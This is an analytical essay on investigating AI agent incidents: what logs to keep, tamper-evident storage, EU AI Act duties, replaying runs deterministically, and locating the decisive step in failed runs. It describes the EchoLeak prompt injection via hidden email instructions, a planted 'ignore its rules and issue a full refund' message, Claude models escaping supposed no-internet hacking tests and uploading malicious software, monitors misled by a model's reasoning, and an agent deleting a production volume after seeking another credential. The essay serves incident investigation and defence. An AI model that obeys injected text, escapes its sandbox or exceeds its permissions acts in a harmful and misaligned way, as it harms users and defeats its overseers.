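Investigators can test such hypotheses with activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, including filters. System documentation covers the model version, its settings and recent changes. Tool information covers what each tool could do, how the agent gained access to it, and its state before and after the agent used it. Investigators may also need access to the model itself.

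Ezell and colleagues match each type of record to the causes it can reveal. For cognitive errors, they list the model's reasoning, its responses and the log's metadata, along with the settings and model access needed for a reconstruction. They leave out the user's prompt and the outside text the model read. That seems a mistake, because an investigator can't show that an agent overlooked a warning without showing that the warning was in its input.

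### A worked case: EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a user's emails and documents. Researchers showed that an attacker could make Copilot reveal confidential data by emailing the user hidden instructions, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues note that the public advisories describe the attack but omit the details that would explain why Copilot followed the instructions.

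The table expands their analysis into hypotheses that an investigator could test.

| Hypothesis | Type of cause | Record needed | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input filter never examined the email | System | Log of the filter | No entry for the email |
| The filter examined the email and passed it | System | Log of the filter, and the change log for the repair | An entry marking the email as safe |
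| The email's particular wording made the attack work | Contextual | The email as Copilot received it, and access to the same model | Reworded versions fail |
| The model mistook the hidden text for the user's request | Cognitive | The model's full input and its reasoning | Reasoning that attributes the instruction to the user |
| The model recognised the text as an outsider's and obeyed anyway | Cognitive | The model's full input and its reasoning | Reasoning that identifies the email as the source, then proceeds |

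The filter's log could be almost enough to settle the first two hypotheses. The two cognitive hypotheses are harder to separate because the chain of thought is not always reliable. They also need different fixes. Microsoft could mark outside text more clearly if the model confused the email with the user's request, but that would do little if the model knew the difference and complied anyway.

### What an adequate log contains

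An investigator who wants to rebuild the decision, and not merely describe it, needs more than a list of commands.

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | A provider can update the model behind a product, and the new version may behave differently |
| System prompt and other rules | Without them, nobody can check whether the agent broke its instructions |
| Complete input at every step | The model chooses its next action from this text |
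| Tool schemas and outputs | A schema is the description of a tool that the model receives, and it may omit a dangerous side effect |
| Sampling settings | They control how much chance enters the model's choice of words |
| Permissions | The owner of a token may be wrong about what it can do |
| Identities | Several people and agents may share one credential |
| Timestamps | They show which of two commands arrived first |
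| State of the systems acted on | The same command is harmless on an empty volume and disastrous on a live database |

Exact repetition may also require the state of the random-number stream from which the software drew.

The log of a long run can easily miss part of the model's complete input. When the text grows too long for the model to take in, the software in many agents replaces earlier parts of the input with a summary, a step called compaction. A log that keeps every original message but not the summary is therefore an inaccurate record of the model's later input, because it still includes the messages that the summary replaced.

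Anthropic found signs that compaction summaries matter when it studied a run of its model Claude Mythos 5. The model was taking a hacking test that was supposed to have no internet access, but it reached the real internet and uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The run had about 1,880 actions and was compacted twice, with a summary replacing earlier context each time. Investigators cut the transcript off at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly before the first compaction, between 5 and 25 per cent of answers acknowledged that they might. Afterwards the figure fell almost to zero, and after the second compaction it rose to about 40 per cent. Anthropic doesn't establish that the summaries caused these changes, but investigators would need the summaries to examine whether they did.

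Some relevant facts never enter an activity log. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent operating a web browser. Its log consists of browser snapshots, which may not show that someone agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

### Recording the action and recording what the model saw

Railway's records could establish that someone used PocketOS's token to delete a volume at a certain time. But an investigator needs the model's inputs to determine whether the agent had read anything that linked the volume to production.

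*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the inputs help. Its dataset, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems working on research questions and software repairs. Human experts labelled each failure with the component responsible and the step at which it became inevitable. An AI investigator then tried to identify both, with and without parts of the record. "Metadata" here means the task, the agents' configuration and the design of the system.

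| Record available | Correct component | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report a 76 per cent gain in finding the step, which is the relative improvement from 17 to 30 per cent. The inputs matter more for finding the step than for finding the component, presumably because an investigator can often tell which component failed from its role, whereas finding the step depends on what information each component had at the time. *ReCast* (2026), which reuses 175 of the runs, counts an average of 25 candidate steps in each. An accuracy of 30 per cent is therefore far better than guessing, though still wrong most of the time.

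When the investigator could also rerun the system from a suspected step, its accuracy in identifying the faulty step rose to 33 per cent. For all these figures, the investigator knew the correct answer to the agent's task. Without that answer, its accuracy with the full record fell to 26 per cent.

The human labels are uncertain too. The experts' first judgments had an agreement score of 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the doubtful cases by discussion. Newer models than those in the study would probably do better, but they still couldn't read inputs that nobody saved. Chen and colleagues also examined 184 failures in an older benchmark, Who&When, which stores only the agents' outputs, and judged that a developer could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21 per cent of them.

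Saving the inputs is not technically difficult. Chen and colleagues placed a small program between the agents and the model that copied every request and reply without changing the agents' code. For systems of several agents, *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) instead builds traceability into the text as it is generated, so that investigators can later tell which agent produced what. This could help when the logs are missing, but it doesn't show what each agent had read.

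### Keeping the record intact

The company that holds the log may also be the company that would have to pay. Tamper-evident storage makes later changes detectable. The usual method uses a hash, a short code computed from a piece of data, which changes if anyone alters the data. The software computes a code for each log entry *e* from the entry itself and the previous code:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

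If someone edits entry 40, the codes for that entry and every later one no longer match. A company that controls the whole log could recompute every code, so it should regularly deposit the latest one with an outsider. An investigator can then check the log against the deposited code.

A hash chain protects only what the software recorded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging of flagged traffic on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. People could then find that traffic only by going back to the raw transcripts. A hash chain would not have revealed that the log entries were missing. Logging should therefore run separately from the safeguards it documents. It should also be out of the agent's reach, since a log stored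 on PocketOS's production volume would have been lost with the backups.

Companies also routinely delete logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Thirty days is long enough to investigate a deleted database, which people notice at once, but too short if an agent miscalculates refunds and nobody discovers the losses until an annual audit. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default period that developers can extend if an investigation becomes necessary, with longer storage for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions.

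Anthropic and OpenAI also offer approved customers zero data retention, under which they store nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that this may prevent a full investigation, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce incidents such as misuse. Such rules would do little about accidents, because a trustworthy customer's agent can also delete the wrong volume.

There are good reasons not to keep everything. A complete log may contain private emails, customer records and working passwords, which makes it a target for thieves. The system prompt and scaffolding may be trade secrets. Companies are also unsure how the law will treat incident data, which discourages them from documenting problems. Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in incident reports and giving investigators fuller logs on request, with secure access to the model if the incident is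 severe enough. This is a reasonable compromise as long as an unredacted copy survives, because redaction can remove key evidence. In the EchoLeak case, the main piece of evidence is an email that a privacy rule would hide.

### Flight recorders and the ethical black box

Airliners carry a flight data recorder, which stores instrument readings and control positions, and a cockpit voice recorder, both in casings that can survive a crash. Many voice recorders keep only the last two hours of sound, and this short retention has also caused problems. After a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the voice recorder kept running on the ground and overwrote the sound of the emergency.

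Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a similar device for robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). The device would continuously record a robot's sensor readings, actions and internal status, so that investigators could find out why the robot behaved as it did. Sensor readings and actions have clear equivalents in an agent's inputs and tool calls. Internal status is harder to match, because a simple robot can record which rule it applied, while a language model's internal state is a vast set of numbers that researchers can only partly interpret.

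Agents are easier to record than pilots in one respect. Nobody can store everything a pilot saw, heard and remembered, but software can save all the data a language model receives during a run. Investigators can later give the same data to the same model.

In aviation, international rules also make prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation and restrict the use of cockpit recordings for other purposes. A company that logs its AI agents thoroughly has no such protection, and its logs may be used as evidence against it.

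### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs, though its main duties are not yet in force. These duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that covers listed uses such as recruitment and law enforcement (Annex III) and AI in certain regulated products (Annex I).

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
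| 19 | Providers keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
| 26 | Deployers keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
| 73 | Providers report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them | 2 August 2026 on paper, but see below |

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs are meant to provide traceability appropriate to the system's intended use. The appliedAI Institute observes that the Act does not specify which data to record and leaves companies to work that out from their risk assessments. A company could perhaps comply with a log that omits the model's inputs, but without them most attempts to reconstruct a decision would fail.

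Article 73 is stricter about preserving evidence. The provider must investigate the incident and inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The article covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Some of these have shorter deadlines, such as ten days for a death. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announcement introduced draft guidance on the duty, including advice on judging whether an AI system caused an incident.

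Sources disagree about when Article 73 takes effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page still gives 2 August 2026. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the postponed dates for incident reporting too. The bank seems right in practice, because Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were also postponed. The amended law also exempts most systems already on the market by the later dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

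Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate reporting duties. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. A draft of the code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, asked companies to report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". Under that wording, a company with poor logs would have to report less.

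The 2026 amendment also lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, order companies under its supervision to retain data. Such an order could stop routine deletion, but it can't recover logs that have already been deleted. The high-risk duties would not have covered the PocketOS agent, because repairing software for car rental firms is not a high-risk use.

### Finding the right runs

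A company may have a complete log of an incident without knowing the incident happened. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. It found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Because there were so many, it relied on an AI agent to search them, and the search missed transcripts from other runs that also had internet access.

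Anthropic came across the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The set included a fourth incident, which had happened in January 2026. The model in that case was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

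The search was difficult partly because of the number of transcripts. In addition, all four prompts had told the model that it had no internet access, and nobody at Anthropic or its testing partner knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open. A log of the intended permissions would have contained the same error. In its July report, Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Network logs are especially useful here because they record the connections a run actually made.

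An AI model used to review transcripts can accept the mistaken reasoning in them. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's chain of thought after a run to look for sabotage and recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated misled them too. A plain search for public IP addresses is cruder, but the model's reasoning can't affect whether it finds a match.

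## Can an agent's run be replayed faithfully?

With a complete log, investigators can try to rerun an incident. Programmers have long done this with ordinary software, using a method called record and replay.

### Record and replay

Most of what a program does is determined by its inputs. The unpredictable inputs, which come from outside the program, are keystrokes, network data, clock readings and random numbers. A record-and-replay debugger saves only those values. To reproduce a crash, it restarts the program and supplies each saved value when the program reads that input, and the program crashes again in the same way.

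*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) adapts this to agents by treating each call to the language model as another unpredictable input. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SymTrace, which records every request the agent makes to the model or a tool, along with the reply. To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the agent's software and intercepts each request. It returns the recorded reply if the request matches the record, and stops the replay if it doesn't. At the step the investigator wants to change, SymTrace makes the change and reconnects the live model and tools.

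At PocketOS, this method could replay the agent's run from a recording up to the credential mismatch, without calling Claude or touching Railway. But the recording can't show what the agent would have done if something had been different. Only the live part of the replay can show that, and it is much harder to control.

### Why the same input can produce different text

A language model computes a score for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software turns the scores into probabilities and usually uses them to pick a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at zero the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Reusing a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, makes the random picks repeatable. Even so, a model often produces different output when it is rerun at temperature zero or with a saved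 seed.

The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces most of the variation to batching. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the chips split up long sums. An agent's output can therefore depend on how many other customers were using the service at the time.

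Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". That difference is harmless, but a single changed token could decide whether an agent asks the user a question or starts searching files. Because an agent reads its own earlier text at every step, the two runs may have little in common after that. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the chips also alters responses, and that small rounding differences can grow into different chains of thought.

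### Deterministic inference since 2025

To remedy this, Thinking Machines Lab used batch-invariant kernels, small programs that run on the chip and add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Other developers quickly took up the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), published the same month, reported an average slowdown of about 34 per cent in SGLang, a popular program for running models. LMSYS also gave each request its own seed, which made output repeatable above temperature zero. A rival program, vLLM, now has a similar mode, which its *Batch Invariance* page still describes as a beta feature that users have to switch on.

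These modes don't yet work everywhere. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the models' scores bit by bit while varying the batch, the way the server divided a long prompt, and its reuse of earlier work. With one Llama model, three of the four production set-ups they tested matched every time. With a small Gemma model, all four produced mismatches in every category of test. Their own system, which comes with a formal proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. (A mismatch in the scores need not change the token the software picks, so these tests are stricter than comparing text.)

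The other obstacle is that deterministic inference can slow a server down. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that batch-invariant kernels can cut a server's output by up to 74 per cent. They recovered much of the loss by keeping the batch at a fixed size and filling empty places with padding. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56 per cent drop in output for a whole batch when just one request in it needed determinism, and suggests this may be why deterministic inference is still mostly limited to debugging and verification.

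To help an investigator, deterministic inference has to be switched on before the incident. If it is switched on afterwards, the model will give the same answer every time, but that may not be the answer the agent gave, because the original was computed in a batch that nobody recorded. Even for a run that was deterministic from the start, Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only with the same model weights, hardware, software and division of work between chips. A company may have replaced several of these by the time a case reaches court.

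### Models that change and tools that cannot be undone

Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but the provider of a hosted model can change or withdraw it. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 24 November the company pointed the name `chat-latest` at a new version, and that it will keep updating the name. A log that contains only that name therefore doesn't show which version the agent used. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) announced the removal of a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 November, so a model can still be available after the conditions in which an agent used it are gone.

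Outsiders also have little control over how a hosted model runs. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, Claude models from Opus 4.7 onward ignore the temperature setting. Microsoft warns that answers may vary even when the seed and the identifier for the server's configuration are the same. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) sent identical requests with identical seeds to a hosted model and reproduced none of four replies, but they reproduced all 34 on a server they controlled. The hosted sample is tiny, though the result is consistent with Microsoft's warning.

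Editing the agent's history can be difficult too. Anthropic lets only the same model or a newer one read the reasoning that Claude Fable 5.1 produced, and its system checks that nothing before that reasoning has changed. An outside investigator who alters an earlier message may therefore have to discard the reasoning that followed it. The provider has more freedom, as Anthropic's study of the Mythos 5 run showed.

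Tools raise a more basic problem, because a replay with real tools would pay the refund twice or attack the same victim again. Luan and colleagues promise a faithful replay only if the investigator resets, isolates or restores everything outside the agent. For PocketOS, that would mean having a copy of the volume and its backups as they stood on 24 April, and a version of Railway's API without the delay the company has since added.

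### Three standards of fidelity

How faithful a replay has to be depends on the claim it is meant to support. The weakest standard in common use requires every visible message and tool result to match the log. Another requires the replay to restore the same state, including files, databases, permissions and things the agent never sees, such as how far a random-number generator has advanced. A third lets individual replays differ from the original as long as the distribution of outcomes stays the same, so that the harm follows as often as it would have from the original position.

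| Claim | What the replay must reproduce |
|---|---|
| The warning was in front of the agent when it sent the command | The printed outputs, including everything the model received |
| The command would have destroyed nothing if the API had delayed it | The underlying state of the systems it acted on |
| This run would have ended well if one step had changed and every chance event had stayed the same | The outputs and the state, including all sources of randomness |
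| An agent in this position deletes the volume about half the time | The distribution of outcomes |

Pakhomov and Nijkamp call a claim about one particular course of events "pathwise". Testing such a claim requires exact replay, with the same random numbers in the edited and unedited runs. To test a distributional claim, the investigator generates many continuations of the edited run and compares them with continuations of the unedited run. The but-for question is about one event, so it looks pathwise. But with hosted models, investigators can usually establish only a distribution, and they need further assumptions to draw a conclusion about a single event.

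### Snapshots that agreed with one another

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether restoring a saved state is enough for exact replay. They used a simulated environment in which either 5 or 20 per cent of tool calls failed at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script, so the model could not cause any differences. At each of 24 points, they took a snapshot, restored it into five copies and let the script continue. The snapshots were identical byte for byte.

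| Comparison | Points that differed, 5% failure rate | Points that differed, 20% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The five copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| A restored copy with the original run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, after restoring the position in the random stream | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

A random-number generator draws in order from a long list of numbers fixed by its seed. If the original run had used 40 numbers before the snapshot, its next tool call would draw the 41st. The snapshot didn't store that position, so each copy started again from the first number. All five copies drew the same wrong numbers and had the same tool calls fail, so they agreed perfectly with each other. Restoring the position removed every difference from the original run. Re-executing the recorded steps from the beginning also worked at all 24 points, because the script used up the same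 numbers on the way.

Comparing copies with one another can show that the restoration is repeatable, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the copies share. The copies matched the original's tool failures about as well as unrelated random draws would have. They differed from the original at 38 and 83 per cent of the points, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculate that random draws would have differed at about 45 and 84 per cent.

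The final result never changed, because the script retried each failed call until it worked. An investigator who compared only final results would have concluded that the replay was perfect. We don't know whether the error would matter with a real model, but it easily could, since a model that meets an unexpected failure may give up or, as at PocketOS, look for another key.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that investigators publish a replay certificate, a measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run under a fixed probe. The probe is the procedure that continues the run, such as the script in their experiment. The reference has to be the original run or a separate reconstruction, not another copy. Investigators should set the required rate in advance and count the restorations that failed. A certificate is valid only for its probe, so one obtained with a script that never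 issues a refund doesn't cover the refund system. In a real incident the original run is over, so the closest substitute is to replay it unedited and compare the result with the log.

The certificate also has to measure the state the replay reached. Pakhomov and Nijkamp criticise a study by Min and colleagues for hashing the list of commands to be re-executed, because the same commands can lead to different states. In AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps for testing agents, they restored a database by copying its files, but the software silently kept using an old version held in memory. Only a direct check of the contents caught this. They found no measured certificate in the agent-replay methods they reviewed, including Shah's.

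### An audit of 71 failed runs

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined how much the verdict on a replay depends on what is compared. They re-ran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an old AppWorld collection, without calling a model. One set of replays used the collection's declared settings, and the other also reset the random-number generator before every step. Each replay had to pass twice.

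| What had to match the original | Passed, declared settings | Passed, generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed outputs, database changes and test verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Test verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Under the strict standard, resetting the generator let 26 more runs replay successfully. Login tokens caused almost all of this difference. AppWorld gives each token a partly random expiry time, which changes the token's text, and 25 replays under the declared settings failed because they printed a different token from the one in the log. When Liu and Lu let the remaining code run anyway, 24 of the 25 ended with the right database changes and verdict, and the other ran out of time.

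Conversely, in four other replays the outputs and verdicts matched, but rows in the phone database differed, including password-reset codes. These differences didn't affect the verdict because the test checks only whether the task's requirements were met.

Printed text still matters, because a live agent reads it and might react to it, while recorded code carries on regardless of what it prints. Two replays can also pass the strict standard and still differ. In one case that passed every check, the replay with resets received the same token at all 20 logins, as the original run had, but the replay under the declared settings received 20 different tokens. The code printed only the first token, so the difference didn't show in the output. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out and tried the first token again. The token still worked in the replay under the declared settings, but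 the replay with resets rejected it. That difference could be decisive when investigating an incident in which an agent had a stray credential.

### When exact replay is impossible

Investigators then have to approximate, and each approximation pushes the answer in its own direction.

**Simulated tools** return recorded or invented replies instead of acting on real systems. Shah uses only such tools. Recorded replies run out quickly, because a live model soon makes a request that isn't in the log. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp regenerated runs with a hosted model, 52 of 56 calls had already left the original path. Someone then has to decide what the tool would have replied, and that decision can determine the outcome. If a mock Railway is written to show an "are you sure?" prompt, the agent will look safer than it was. A careless mock can also reveal to the agent that the tools are simulated,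 and an agent that believes nothing is real may take more risks.

**Rebuilt environments** replace the real systems with a working copy. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated retailer's back office. Before each experiment, they re-executed the recorded actions and checked every result byte for byte. They kept a failed run only if replaying its original action led to success at most 20 per cent of the time, and a successful run only if the rate was at least 80 per cent. This left 103 of the 143 candidates. The filter makes sense for a benchmark, but it biases the sample by removing failures in which luck played a large part, and a one-off disaster may well be one of those. Replay also works better for simple runs. Under the declared settings in Liu and Lu's audit, all 41 runs with at most one login passed the strict standard, but only one of the 30 with more did.

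People who reconstruct a single incident work from a report, so they include the hazards that someone noticed and may miss others. They may also have to use a different model from the original, as Wang and colleagues did for the Replit deletion.

**Repeated sampling** measures how often each outcome occurs instead of trying to reproduce the run exactly. The crude version restarts the whole task, which also resamples every decision before the one in question. Luan and colleagues tried this on 536 failed runs at temperature zero. Full reruns reproduced the same failure 68 per cent of the time, and replays of the recorded steps did so 81 per cent of the time. An investigator who adds a warning to the prompt and sees the rerun succeed may therefore credit the warning for a success that was due to chance, a bias that makes corrections look more effective than they are.

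Holding the earlier steps fixed reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because the model still makes new choices in the later steps. To account for this, Canale and Soulis pair every correction with a placebo replay, which restores the same state and repeats the agent's original action. They run five continuations of each and subtract the placebo's success rate from the correction's. If the harm disappears in four of five corrected replays but also in two of five placebos, the correction's estimated effect is 40 percentage points rather than 80.

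## Which step in the run made the difference?

Once investigators can restart a run from any recorded point, they have to decide which point to test. The agent has often made its decision before the step that did the damage. Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it and calls the refund tool. The tool call moved the money, but the agent had already decided to issue the refund. A developer who blames the decision rather than the call will look at what the agent had just read and find the planted instruction, instead of examining the refund tool.

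Researchers look for the decisive step, the earliest step in a failed run whose correction alone would have changed the outcome. This definition is counterfactual, but in most methods a person or a language model reads the transcript and picks a step. I'll call the language model a judge model to distinguish it from judges in court. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that reading can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They cite a catalogue of agent failures in which faulty checking was also common in successful runs. So even if the agent never verified its work in a failed run, that may not explain the failure.

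### Reading the transcript

The 2025 Who&When benchmark is a common test of this kind of reading. It contains failed runs by teams of AI agents, and each run is labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. Early scores were low. Shah reports a best accuracy of about 14 per cent for finding the exact step, and *DoVer* (2025) reached only about 20 per cent with GPT-5, even after improving the instructions. Accuracy also depended heavily on the type of system. In *AgenTracer* (2025), GPT-4.1 found the decisive step in 3 per cent of runs from hand-built systems, but in 22 to 30 per cent of runs from automatically generated systems.

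*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. Its method maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then follows each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films, another agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings, and the final answer was five shared films instead of six. The method traced the error to the comparison, which matched the label.

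They also tested a second dataset, *Who&When Pro*, whose 12,326 failed runs are labelled differently. Its makers replay a successful run exactly up to some step, inject an error there, let the run continue and, according to *ReCast*, keep the error only if the run then fails. The label is therefore correct by construction, unless chance in the continuation caused the failure.

| Test | Reading the whole transcript at once | Method of Deng and colleagues |
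|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs | 15–18% | 49–53% |
| *Who&When Pro*, 300 text runs | 68–72% | 76–80% |

(The ranges cover three language models.)

The high scores in the bottom row may be partly due to the errors having been planted, since planted errors evidently have a recognisable style. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words of the agent's reasoning. It looked at one step at a time, so it couldn't check a step against earlier ones. It still picked the faulty step in 95 per cent of the runs from one agent system and in all 311 runs from another. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 59 per cent of those 311 runs.

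Natural errors can be harder to find than planted ones. In another dataset, which contains both, a similar classifier found 66 per cent of the planted errors but only 20 per cent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48 per cent of the planted errors and 55 per cent of the natural ones. The error in a real incident is usually natural, so the scores of about 50 per cent on Who&When are a better guide to how well these methods would work on a real log than the 80 per cent on its successor.

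### Why naming the last step scores so well

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tried a rule that names the last step of every run without reading any of it. On three sets of runs from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from airline and retail customers, the rule matched the label 67, 88 and 96 per cent of the time. Canale and Soulis cite the range as though it held for existing tests in general, which goes too far. On the hand-built half of Who&When the same rule scores 12 per cent. (That was still better than the best result in the original Who&When study for those runs.)

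The rule does well on τ-bench because most failures there are omissions. The agent gives up, often by handing the customer to a human, even though nothing it has done makes the task impossible to complete. Such a run has no decisive step in the strict sense, so by convention the label goes on the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

Naagarajan and Streif also replayed each run to find the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11 per cent, had such a turning point. On those failures alone, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

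Deletions and wrong payments are harmful actions, so they do have a turning point of this sort. At PocketOS it would be the delete command, because until then the agent could still have finished its task without doing harm. In the refund example it would be the tool call. This check finds where the harm became irreversible, but the agent may have chosen its course earlier, and an investigator may want to find that earlier step instead.

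### Measuring the chance of success at every step

To find that earlier point, one can restart the agent from each step of its own run and see how often it still succeeds. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for coding agents. They define the value of a run after *t* steps as

*V*(*h*ₜ) = Pr[success | the history *h*ₜ and the steps still allowed],

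and the loss at step *t* as *V*(*h*ₜ₋₁) − *V*(*h*ₜ). The decisive step is the one with the largest loss.

As an invented example, suppose an agent solves a task 80 per cent of the time. In one run it adopts a wrong diagnosis at step 12, and its chance of success falls to 20 per cent. The chance reaches zero by step 25, and the first error message appears at step 30. A reader is likely to blame the step with the error message, although the task was already lost by then. In a failed run, the net drop in the chance of success equals the chance at the start, so step 12 accounts for 60 of the 80 points, or three quarters of the failure. The later steps, up to step 25, account for the other 20 points.

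Shen and colleagues then compared these curves with the answers of four judge models on 47 failed runs. Seven of the 188 answers named the decisive step. The agent's chance of success didn't fall at 66 per cent of the steps the models named. The models also disagreed with one another, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A human annotator did somewhat better, but the agent's chance of success didn't fall at five of the ten human-labelled steps that Shen and colleagues tested.

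The judge models may still have identified real mistakes. An agent can make a mistake from which it would usually recover, leaving its chance of success unchanged. This is again the distinction between breach and causation, and an investigator needs restarts to tell whether a mistake found by reading the run mattered.

The method needs many restarts, 331 for an average run. It also measures each step against the agent's own usual behaviour. In 28 of the 150 tasks the agent failed all eight initial attempts, and when a run starts with almost no chance of success, no step can lower that chance much. If an agent deleted the volume every time it met a login problem, the method would find no decisive step after the problem appeared. Finding fault with that agent would require comparing its actions with something other than its own usual behaviour.

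### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, starts from the harm and asks at which step a fresh decision would still have avoided it. It treats the run as a causal model:

τ = [*s*₀, (*a*₁, *o*₁), (*a*₂, *o*₂), …, (*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ), *y*]

Before step *k* the agent is in state *s*ₖ, which comprises its system prompt, its tool descriptions and the full history of messages. It picks an action *a*ₖ, partly at random, and the tool returns a result *o*ₖ. At the end, *y* scores the outcome from 0 to 1 by a rule that the investigator supplies, such as whether the agent paid the refund. An intervention changes one element, and the agent then makes all its later decisions afresh. Shah defines five:

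| Intervention | What changes at step *k* | Example in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | The same model decides again from the same state | Let the agent reconsider the refund |
| Force an action | The investigator picks the action | Make it ask a manager |
| Replace an observation | The tool returns something else | Return an order too old to refund |
| Edit the context | The history differs | Remove the planted instruction |
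| Change the policy | A different model takes over | Let a newer model finish the task |

Locating the cause relies on resampling, because it requires no opinion about what the agent should have done. The investigator keeps every step before *k* unchanged, has the agent redo step *k* and continue to the end, and repeats this many times. Since the harm occurred in the actual run, the step's effect is the share of these continuations in which it does not occur.

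An invented example shows a complication. Suppose that after reading the customer's message, the agent decides in 60 per cent of runs to give a refund, and that whenever it decides to, it pays the refund.

| Step resampled | Refund paid | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 60% | −40 points |
| Decide to refund | 60% | −40 points |
| Call the refund tool | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

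The lookup had no bearing on the refund, but it seems to matter as much as the decision because when the agent redoes the lookup, it also redoes every later step, including the decision. The effect measured for the lookup therefore includes changes that came from later steps, so the size of the effect can't identify the cause.

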